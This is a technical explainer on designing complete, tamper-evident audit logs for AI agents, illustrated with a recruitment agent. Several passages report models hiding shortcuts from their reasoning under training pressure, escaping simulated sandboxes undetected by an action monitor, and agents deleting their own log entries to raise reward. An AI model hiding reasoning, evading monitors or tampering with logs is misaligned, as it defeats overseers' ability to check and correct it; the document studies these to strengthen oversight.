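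| Proposal | Approval | Execution | Effect | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | 7c1e at 14:32:05 | 7c1e at 14:32:06 | Accepted | The company sent the message that the recruiter approved |
| 7c1e | 7c1e at 14:32:05 | b09a at 14:32:09 | Accepted | The company sent a different message |
| 7c1e | 7c1e at 14:32:05 | 7c1e at 14:31:58 | Accepted | The message went out before the approval, if the clocks agree |
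| 7c1e | "Approved", with no hash | b09a at 14:32:09 | Accepted | The log doesn't show which message the recruiter approved |
| 7c1e | 7c1e at 14:32:05 | 7c1e at 14:32:06 | No such address | The recruiter approved the message, but the applicant didn't receive it |

The case in the fourth row is probably the most common, because many approval screens record only a click. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a live system attach to each approval a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action.

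The comparison also has to ignore harmless differences. If the mail service adds a legal footer, the hash of the whole message will change even though nothing important is different. Writing the same score as "41" in one system and "41.0" in another also produces different hashes. The company should therefore decide in advance which parts to hash, such as the recipient, the text and any attachments, and have every system write them in the same format.

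Sharif's draft separates authorization from execution by requiring one record before a high-risk system sends a message, changes a database or delegates a task, and another record afterwards. The original version, from March 2026, had no such rule and allowed software to write the whole log after the event. Such a log can show that an email was sent, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked the email first.

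The August version still has two weaknesses. It uses the outcome "success" for both authorized and completed actions, so an auditor who counts successes could count the same email twice, or count one that was never sent. Faulty or dishonest software could also fill in the field for when it wrote the record incorrectly. An outside timestamp would help, but the draft makes it optional.

### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

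The entry for the rejection has no field for the text that the model wrote while working out the score. Experts disagree about whether it should. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to log this text, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Tool calls show little of this. If the agent considered asking the applicant for a copy of the licence and decided against it, only its written reasoning would show this. The same report cites Google's more cautious recommendation to record intermediate reasoning steps "where feasible".

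Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude written reasoning because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and the model provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

The variation mainly makes the text hard to search or compare. It's a weak reason to exclude the text, because a saved copy doesn't change. The privacy concern is real, but it also applies to CVs and prompts, many of which the company has to keep anyway. The contract is a stronger reason. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the company can't keep the full text. If it does receive the text, California's employment rules probably require it to keep the text for four years, so a company hiring there shouldn't exclude it without legal advice.

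Sharif proposes an optional hash of the reasoning as a compromise. The hash can show that a saved copy is unaltered, but it is useless if nobody saved a copy.

#### Does the text show why the model acted?

A model sometimes mentions in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut, meaning a way to score well without doing the task properly, but a company can't rely on this. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a small training run at Google that wasn't part of any production model. The run accidentally penalised the model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning,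 while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This suggests the penalty taught the model to leave them out of its reasoning text. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company that buys an agent usually doesn't know whether its model's provider was as careful.

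Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so it is well worth checking the text for admissions. If the recruitment agent wrote that it had marked the applicant down for a foreign-sounding name, that would reveal a serious problem and suggest where to investigate. But if the text mentions only the missing licence, the name may still have been a factor.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than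 they expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Comparing a CV with a list of job requirements is probably easier than that, so a model might settle on a score of 41 before it writes any explanation.

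Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use.

Logging only actions has its own risks. AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's actual attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The published figures don't show how much better the monitor would have done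 if it could also read the reasoning.

The sensible policy is to keep the model's written reasoning where the provider supplies it and the contract allows it, but to store it as a payload, separate from the factual fields. Its label should be something like "text the model wrote before the action". A label such as "reason for rejection" could lead a recruiter to copy the text into a letter to the applicant as established fact.

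### Which settings to record for a second run

Running the agent again with "no match" changed to "match" is a better way to find out whether the licence result caused the low score. But a second run may turn out differently even if nobody changes anything.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely piece, but the same input can still produce different results. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, causing tiny rounding differences. If two possible words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and everything the model writes afterwards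 may change too.

Small differences add up over a long task. If the agent had an independent 99% chance of repeating each of its 25 actions, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 78% of the time. Conditions may also have changed since the first run. For example, the licence register may have a new entry, or the provider may have replaced the model.

To make a second run as close as possible to the first, the company should record:

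- the exact model version that the provider returned with the reply, because a general model name may refer to different versions on different days
- the full instructions to the model, including the company's own
- the temperature, any limit on how long the model may reason, and the seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable where the provider supports it
- the tools available to the agent and their descriptions, since the model uses these to choose what to do
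- anything the agent remembered from earlier tasks, and the date and time it was working with
- the tools' replies, so that the second run can use the register's answer from 10 March 2028 instead of today's

Most of these stay the same throughout one application, so the company doesn't need to repeat them in all 25 entries. Sharif recommends putting a hash of the configuration, the list of tools and the operating parameters in the first record of each session, and uses a separate type of record for later changes. The company also has to save the configuration itself, because nobody can rebuild it from a hash.

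Some providers don't let customers set the temperature or a seed. The entry should then record "not available" rather than leave the field blank, so that an investigator doesn't look for a value that never existed.

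## Capturing every action

A log with all the right fields can still have gaps, because a recorder captures only what passes through it. Many companies start with the logging in the agent framework, the program around the model that turns its text into tool calls. This record is detailed, but it misses actions the agent triggers through other programs, and nothing outside the framework confirms it.

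### Where a recorder can sit

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account, such as a closing summary | What the agent reports having done, and why | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent, or anyone who can change its instructions |
| Hooks in the framework (code that runs at each step) | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Actions by programs outside the framework | The software firm or the framework's administrator |
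| Tool gateway | Every call sent through it, with the inputs, the reply and any rule check | Calls by another route, and later effects | The gateway's administrator |
| Operating-system records | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Usually the task behind them | The machine's administrator |
| Network records | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent | The content of encrypted traffic | The network team |
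| Cloud records | Requests to the cloud provider's services, and the account used | The prompt behind a request, and often access to individual files | The company's cloud administrator |
| The tools' own logs | What each tool received and did | The agent's wider task, and its identity if it shares an account | The tool's owner |

An agent's summary can help an investigator find the right part of the log, but it is weak evidence of what happened. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked, and did so unasked when it raised their reward.

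Framework hooks capture the most context, but according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They also found accidental gaps in the logs. For example, the coding framework SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the framework refused the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, but an investigator couldn't tell from the log that the model had attempted them.

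A tool gateway is a program that all of an agent's tool calls must pass through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check permission at every tool call instead of granting broad permission at the start. A gateway can check each call and record the result at the same time. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway, so the gateway should hold the password for the mail service, and the company should block direct connections from the agent's machine.

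Operating-system records can reveal actions that bypassed the gateway. *AgentSight* (2025) records both the agent's encrypted exchanges with the model and its actions on the machine. It does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs in the core of an operating system. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentSight follows only the agent's program and the programs it starts. In its example, an attacker gets an agent to schedule a script. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. The agent has exited by then, so AgentSight can't link the connection to the agent.

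AgentLoupe instead labels the files an agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens them. It slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues tried it on only two attacks and haven't measured how often it links unrelated events. The recruitment agent could create the same problem without an attacker, by scheduling a rejection for Monday morning.

For a rejection email, the company running the agent should have at least the gateway's record and the mail service's log, with the framework's log for context. The mail service's log is the best evidence of what was sent, and the company often can't alter it.

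### What products record by default

Default settings often leave out details that an investigator would need. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, exports no events until an administrator enters an address to send them to, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The events then include each tool call and whether a user approved it, rejected it or had already permitted it. Current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the company turns them on for its devices. This setting doesn't affect sessions that start on the web or a phone, so the same task can leave a fuller record if an employee starts it on a laptop.

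Anthropic also offers the Compliance API, a separate service for retrieving records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that the API now includes transcripts from both products, in beta. The API still excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon Bedrock.

In Solace Agent Mesh, a system for running several agents, audit logging is on by default. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains that an administrator can disable it for each component. The system then still checks permissions but doesn't record the checks. Even when logging is on, the audit records leave out tool inputs. The system also logs successful permission checks as debugging messages, so a company that filters those out would presumably lose the records of those checks.

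Cloud defaults have similar gaps. CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon's cloud business AWS, records management events by default but records data events only if the customer turns them on, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. If the company stores its CVs on AWS, the default log would show that someone changed the storage settings but not that the agent opened a particular CV.

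If the customer has auditing enabled, Microsoft automatically logs the use of its own Copilot products, including which files Copilot accessed. To log the use of other companies' AI applications, the customer has to turn on a paid service. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, customers can disable the audit logs but not the collection of administrative events. Those logs contain Microsoft's identifier for a conversation but not its text.

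A product may not log everything its documentation says it logs by default. Researchers at the software company Datadog changed settings on Copilot Studio agents, waited 24 hours and searched the log. It was missing four kinds of administrative event listed in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft fixed all four after Datadog reported them in September 2025, but Datadog later found that two were again not being logged consistently. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had failed to record some access to files and that Microsoft fixed the flaw without notifying customers.

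### From a list of routes to a matching record

The company should begin by listing every route by which the agent can act. The agent's passwords, access keys and permitted network connections are a better starting point than its design documents, because they show what it can do as well as what someone intended. For the recruitment agent, the list might include:

- calls to the document store, the applicant database and the mail service
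- messages to the verification firm's agent
- scripts and commands it can run
- tasks it can schedule for later
- files and memory that other programs or later sessions will read

Files belong on the list because an agent can act through them indirectly. In Bao and colleagues' second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file, and a later session read the file and carried out the instruction.

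Each route then needs a recorder or a block. Scripts need particular care, since one tool call can run a script that performs hundreds of actions. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool for running scripts, it performed 86% of its 1,283 actions that way, and the logs had one entry per script. A single "script completed" entry could hide 400 rejection emails. The company could stop scripts from reaching the mail service except through the gateway, which would record each email separately. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* also warns against recording only errors, which would miss the mistaken licence search.

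#### Identifiers and clocks

All the entries for one application should share an identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three for work that agents delegate: one for the whole workflow, one for the step, and one for the step that called it. The entry for the licence search would carry application number 20417, the verification firm's reference V-5531, and action 10 as the step that called it. The framework or gateway should attach these identifiers, because a model might drop or alter them. Cowork similarly gives every event that results from one prompt the same prompt identifier.

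The approval and the warehouse rejection were only a second apart, so a mail gateway whose clock ran two seconds slow would log them in the wrong order. The company should therefore set all its machines' clocks from the same source, and regularly measure and record how far the clocks differ.

Small differences between clocks will remain, so the order of events shouldn't depend on clocks alone. Solace numbers the events within each running program, which settles their order within that program but not between programs. A stronger method is to have the approval system issue a new code for each approval and the mail gateway refuse to send any rejection that lacks one. Each rejection must then have come after its approval, even if the clocks disagree.

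#### Comparing the log with the tools' records

The company should regularly compare the agent's log with the tools' own records and look for entries missing from either. If an email appears only in the mail service's records, that suggests the log is missing an entry or the email was sent by a route the company doesn't know about. If it appears only in the agent's log, delivery may have failed or the entry may be false.

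Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's log records three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the last explanation.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. They kept a separate record of what passed between the framework, the model and the computer, then altered copies of the framework's records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a related test, AI models that read only the framework's record either missed about half of the alterations or wrongly flagged many unaltered records.

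### When the recorder fails

Standard software may let an agent keep acting when its recorder fails. Theodoro replayed agent sessions through common telemetry software with its default settings and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that forward the records. The actions continued, and in the 277 runs analysed, each about two minutes long, an average of 6.8% of the actions appeared in no record.

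Halting the agent is defensible when an action is hard to undo, matters to someone and can wait. A rejection email is a good example, because the company can't take it back and the applicant loses little if it arrives an hour late. The gateway should save an entry before it sends the email, and hold the email if the save fails. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and recording it before it ran. An application involving 25 actions would therefore take about a fifth of a second longer.

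If the gateway crashes after saving the entry, the log will show a proposed email without a result. The company should then check with the mail service before the agent tries again, or the applicant may receive two rejections.

An agent can defensibly continue without recording its actions when stopping would do more harm than the gap in the log. An agent that is blocking a cyberattack shouldn't stop just because a disk is full. Continuing is also reasonable for harmless, repeatable steps, such as converting a CV to another format. A strict rule to halt creates a security weakness, because anyone who can crash the recorder can also stop the agent.

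A compromise is to store a limited number of entries on the agent's machine and forward them later. The recruitment agent averages about 350 actions in ten minutes, so the company might let it store that many entries and, once it reaches the limit, allow it to read files but not to send or delete anything. The log should show when the interruption began and ended, and who allowed the agent to continue. The recorder should also write a test entry every minute, so that an alarm can go off when one is missing. Otherwise, the agent may run unrecorded for days without anyone noticing.

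### Testing whether the log is complete

Suppose a tester has the agent carry out 300 randomly chosen actions, and all 300 appear in the log. This is good evidence that the log is complete, but not proof. If 1% of all actions were missing, each test action would have a 99% chance of appearing, and all 300 would appear with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A larger missing share would make this result less likely. The 95% upper bound on the missing share is therefore about 1%, so the recruitment agent could still be taking 500 unlogged actions a day.

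When nothing is missing from a test, dividing 3 by the number of test actions gives a good approximation of this bound.

| Test actions | Missing from the log | 95% upper bound on the missing share | Unseen actions a day this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 500 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | About 790 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 150,000 | 0 | 0.002% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that:

- the test actions are a random sample of everything the agent does, by every route and at every time of day
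- the recorder loses actions independently of one another
- the recorder treats test actions like real ones
- the tester matches actions to log entries without mistakes

Testers can only sample routes that someone has listed, so a test can give a perfect result even while a forgotten script sends emails unrecorded. Missing records also tend to come in blocks. If the agent works around the clock, a nightly 15-minute logging outage would lose the records of about 520 actions, and a test at noon wouldn't detect it.

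It's better to test one action from each of 300 applications, at different times, than to run 12 complete test applications that produce 300 actions. If the recorder tends to lose whole applications, the tester who runs 12 has only 12 independent samples, and the upper bound rises to 22%.

Even then, the test gives little information about any one kind of action. If each application involves one licence search, a random sample of 300 actions would contain only about 12 searches. Even if all 12 appeared in the log, as many as 440 of the day's 2,000 searches could be missing. The company should test 300 licence searches and 300 rejections separately. It should also repeat the tests after software updates, since a gap can return after a fix, as one did in Copilot Studio.

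#### Estimating what every log missed

Theodoro uses a different method, capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. Suppose the telemetry contains 900 actions, the final state of the databases and mailboxes shows 600, and 540 appear in both. The telemetry then recorded 90% of the actions that left a visible result. If it also recorded 90% of the others, the true total is 1,000, although the two records together contain only 960.

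In Theodoro's main test, a 95% interval based on this idea contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed technical checks. Counting them as misses gives 269 of 300, which doesn't clearly meet the study's 90% target. Without the final state, the interval contained the total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages affected both telemetry logs.

Capture-recapture can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no visible result, and the interval contained the true total only 19% of the time. In another, which matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true total only 40% of the time. The method is therefore useful as an extra check, but it can't replace a gateway that records every action.

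### Agents that cross company boundaries

No single party holds the whole record of the warehouse rejection. The software firm, the company and the verification firm each hold part of it, and the register's operator may have a record of the search as it arrived. If the verification firm's agent delegates the search to a third agent, the company may not know whom to ask.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping such records coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Here, the operator is probably the software firm. It can attach identifiers to outgoing requests, but it can't make the verification firm keep them unless a contract requires it.

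Systems designed for this problem are still incomplete. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a way for agents from different organisations to identify themselves and keep signed logs. Its log records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the inputs, but not yet who delegated to whom. This omission is serious, since Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that in a dispute between two organisations, a neutral party must be able to verify who asked whom without trusting either organisation.

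The companies could solve this by exchanging receipts. The recruitment agent's request would include the application number, the name to search for and the limits of the task. The verification firm would return a signed receipt with its own reference, the exact name it searched for, the result from the register and the time, and both sides would keep copies. If the request contained "Katarzyna Nowak" and the receipt "Katarzyna Novak", the company could detect the mistake automatically before it rejected anyone.

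A receipt is still the verification firm's own account of its search. To check it, the company could occasionally submit test applicants who have agreed to take part and whose licences it has already confirmed. A "no match" for one of them would reveal a problem even if the company never saw the firm's log.

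## Making tampering detectable

Even a complete log is of little use in a dispute if someone may have altered it. The warehouse applicant's lawyer could fairly ask for evidence that the entries for 10 March 2028 have not changed since the gateway wrote them that day.

Several parties might have altered an agent's logs. Someone who breaks into the log server might delete the traces. The company that runs the agent can edit its own log, and a complaint gives it a reason to. A vendor might want to hide a mistake, such as a verification firm's search for the wrong name. An agent with write access to the log might delete its own entries, as some agents have done in tests.

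The agent is the easiest to guard against, because the company can deny it access to the log and have the gateway write the entries. The company itself is the hardest, because it has had the log's secret keys from the start and can take its time. An intruder arrives late and usually without the keys, so a design that works well against intruders can be useless against the company.

Sharif's draft log format recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway, write the records in more sensitive systems, and argues that this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". The draft overlooks that the company administering the component does have such an incentive.

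### Linking each entry to the one before

Suppose the log held only four entries about the warehouse applicant. In a hash chain, every entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so each entry's own hash depends on everything before it:

hᵢ = H(eventᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, ‖ means "followed by", and h₀ is a row of zeros. SHA-256, the usual function, produces 32 bytes. The table shortens each hash to four characters.

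| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The licence check returns "no match" | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | The agent scores the applicant 41 | 3f9a | c207 |
| 3 | Recruiter R-12 approves message 7c1e | c207 | 58be |
| 4 | The mail gateway sends message 7c1e | 58be | e61d |

If someone changes the score from 41 to 14 to make the rejection look more reasonable, the hash of entry 2 changes too. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c207, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch and see where it is. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also breaks the chain.

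A more careful forger would put the new hash into entry 3, recompute the hash of entry 3, and put that into entry 4. The hash function is public and needs no password, so the forger can do this in a fraction of a second and leave a consistent chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, concludes that detecting a complete replacement requires something the forger can't also replace, such as a signature or a checkpoint that someone else keeps.

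Someone can also change or delete entry 4, the last in the chain, without breaking a link, because no later entry contains e61d. Security researchers call deleting the newest entries a truncation attack.

### Signatures, and keys that expire

Producing a digital signature requires a private key, but checking one requires only the public key. If the gateway signs every entry, an intruder without the private key can recompute the hashes but not the signatures. The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log without detection, because the remaining signatures are all valid.

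Signatures don't protect against the company, which controls the gateway and its key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system that signs whole agent runs, but acknowledges that whoever keeps the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The signing procedure in Sharif's draft uses the agent's private key, although another part of the draft recommends a separate key for an independent recorder. A company that followed the procedure literally would give the signing key to the software it wants to check.

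An intruder who takes over the gateway may also find the key there. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a way to protect the entries written before the break-in. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. The logging machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. In simplified form:

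Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over just after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't use it to forge the first 500 entries. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. If the company also runs the trusted machine, the company has A₀ and can forge any entry, so someone else should run that machine.

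#### What no key can protect

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of their paper, Schneier and Kelsey explain that once an intruder controls the logging machine, no such scheme can stop them from making it write whatever they want. If someone takes over the gateway at noon, an investigator can still verify the morning's entries, but the afternoon's may be false even if their hashes and codes are valid. The investigator also has to establish when the break-in happened, and the log may not show this.

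Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, only reveal it. Prevention requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey note that if a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, the logging machine can send each entry there as it is created. Most companies now have such a connection, so immediately copying entries to another machine is often simpler than using expiring keys.

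Many systems put events in a queue and log them a moment later, so an intruder who gains full control during that moment can alter even the entries about the break-in itself. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that computes an authentication code for each event immediately, in the core of the operating system. In the paper's tests, other systems lost 31% to 98% of events under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. The recruitment agent's load is very light, at one entry every 1.7 seconds on average, but the company's operating-system records are much busier and could suffer such losses.

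### Proving one entry without showing the rest

With only a hash chain, the company can't easily prove that entry 3 is genuine without handing over the entries that connect it to a trusted hash. Most of those would concern other applicants. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. For the four entries, the company computes:

P = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

Q = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

M = H(P ‖ Q)

M is the root of the tree. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the batch, the company gives the lawyer entry 3, h₄ and P. The lawyer hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get Q, and combines P with Q to get M. If the result equals the root from that day, entry 3 hasn't changed. The lawyer has seen two extra hashes but no other entry.

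The number of hashes in a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes. The recruitment agent would take more than four years to write that many entries.

The tree's root hash depends on every entry, including the last, so a reader who has the original root can detect a change to any of them. But someone who can replace both the entries and the root can build a new tree whose root matches the altered entries.

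A company also has to prevent whole batches from disappearing. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the root of each batch with the value for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes batch 7, the value for batch 8 no longer matches anything that remains. A person with access to everything could still recompute the values from batch 7 onwards, so at least one value has to be stored where that person can't change it.

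### Lodging a hash with an outsider

Anchoring means sending Rₜ to an outside party or a public ledger. If the company later changes the score to 14 and rebuilds the chain, the tree and the links between batches, the new Rₜ will differ from the one it sent.

Anchoring can also expose a fork, meaning two versions of a log that share a beginning and then diverge. Suppose the company shows its auditor a version in which R-12 approved the rejection, and shows the applicant a version in which a senior manager did. Each version is internally consistent, so neither reader would notice a problem alone, but only one version can match the anchored value.

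| Layer | What it exposes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits, deletions and reordering before the last entry | Changes to the last entry, truncation, a complete rewrite |
| Signatures | A rewrite by someone without the key | A rewrite by the keyholder, truncation |
| Merkle tree | A change to any entry in the batch, if the reader has the original root | Replacement of the entries together with the root |
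| Linked batches | A missing batch | A rewrite of every batch from some point onwards |
| Anchoring | A rewrite or a fork of anything already anchored | Changes made before anchoring, and entries that were missing or false from the start |

#### Whom the verifier has to trust

All the methods in the next table can protect a log against later changes, but each asks the applicant's lawyer to trust someone different.

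| Method | How it works | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unalterable storage | The storage system refuses changes and deletions for a set period | Whoever administers the storage |
| Signed digests | The log's host regularly signs a hash of the recent entries | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Timestamping service | An outside service signs the hash together with the time | The service's key and clock |
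| Transparency log | An outside service adds the hash to a list that can only grow | The service, though less so if independent witnesses check the list |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the hash in a shared ledger | The network's continued operation and its resistance to rewriting |

Unalterable storage prevents changes, while the other methods reveal them. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when the company combines it with a hash chain. It is less persuasive to outsiders if the company runs the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly warns that people relying on a log that the operator controls must still trust the operator, even if nobody can alter earlier entries.

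AWS's CloudTrail, a common example of signed digests, produces signed files of hashes that customers can use to check the activity logs AWS delivers to them. An applicant might reasonably trust AWS, which has no stake in the rejection. However, Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that these digests cover records of requests to the cloud, not the content of an agent's prompts and replies.

A timestamp proves that a hash existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A dishonest company could obtain timestamps for two versions of its log and later produce whichever suits it. Transparency logs make this harder because outsiders can see the list of entries. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Transparency logs can provide two kinds of proof, which *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) traces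 to the relevant internet specification. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is on the list, and a consistency proof shows that a newer version of the list contains the older one unchanged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues somewhat overstate the case for public blockchains when they argue that only these let two parties settle a dispute without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand. A court can accept a timestamp from a reputable service even if the applicant never agreed to that service. A blockchain also requires some preparation. A company with two undisclosed addresses could anchor two histories, so their design has each recorder publish its address separately. If the same address anchors two values for one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

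The company and the verification firm already have a contract, so they can name a timestamping service or transparency log in it. This is probably cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this for parties that have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from many organisations deal with one another without a contract.

### What the Agent Flight Recorder tests found

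Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their prototype in five configurations, each adding to the one before. They measured speed on simulated agents making up to 10,000 tool calls, in 30 runs with different random seeds. To test detection, they altered a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Configuration | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Size per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
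|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields added | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle tree and linked batches added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system therefore takes about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a typical entry. The paper describes this as the time the system "adds", but a plain log already takes 20, so the tamper protection and structured fields together add about 27. Similarly, 240 of the 512 bytes are extra. For the recruitment agent, 48 microseconds per entry comes to about 2.4 seconds of computing a day.

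One entry in every hundred takes much longer because it completes a batch. The recorder then has to build the tree and, in the full configuration, prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. The 30 milliseconds don't include sending that transaction over the network, which a live system could do in the background.

In a replay of 38 real events from five runs of a coding agent, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer than a plain log at the median. This supports the claim that the overhead is small, but 38 events are very few, and none involved an approval or a delegation.

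Newer measurements on a larger set of real records support this. *Soei* (2026) turned five months of one developer's agent activity, 42,398 events, into a tamper-evident record of 15 megabytes. A single laptop core checked the whole record in about a third of a second. The recruitment agent logs slightly more than 42,398 entries a day, so a nightly check of its log should take little computing time. However, *Soei*'s tampering test changed only one event.

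#### Why the chain missed one change in ten

The 90% in the table means the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed them only at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. If the altered entry had been picked at random from all 10,000, the chain would have missed the change only once in 10,000 attempts. But a real attacker doesn't choose at random, and the newest entry is often the one worth changing.

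The Merkle tree closed this gap in the tests partly because 10,000 entries fill exactly 100 batches of 100, so the last entry was always in a finished batch with a root. In a running system, up to 99 of the newest entries have no root yet and depend on the chain alone.

The perfect scores also depend on the verifier having genuine hashes to compare with. An intruder who could replace both the entry and the stored root would defeat the unanchored Merkle tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether an intruder has cut off the end of a log requires copies on another machine. They didn't compare their system with signed digests or timestamping services, so the tests don't show that a blockchain works better than these simpler methods. Nor did they test whether all of an agent's actions reach the recorder, which they explicitly exclude from the system's goals.

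### Fifty thousand entries a day

The recruitment agent's 50,000 entries a day make 500 batches of 100. Proving that an entry belongs to its batch takes seven hashes, because a tree with six levels covers only 64 entries and one with seven covers 128. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 224 bytes, which is small enough to email to the applicant's lawyer. The lawyer would also need the entry itself, the value for the previous batch and a pointer to the anchor.

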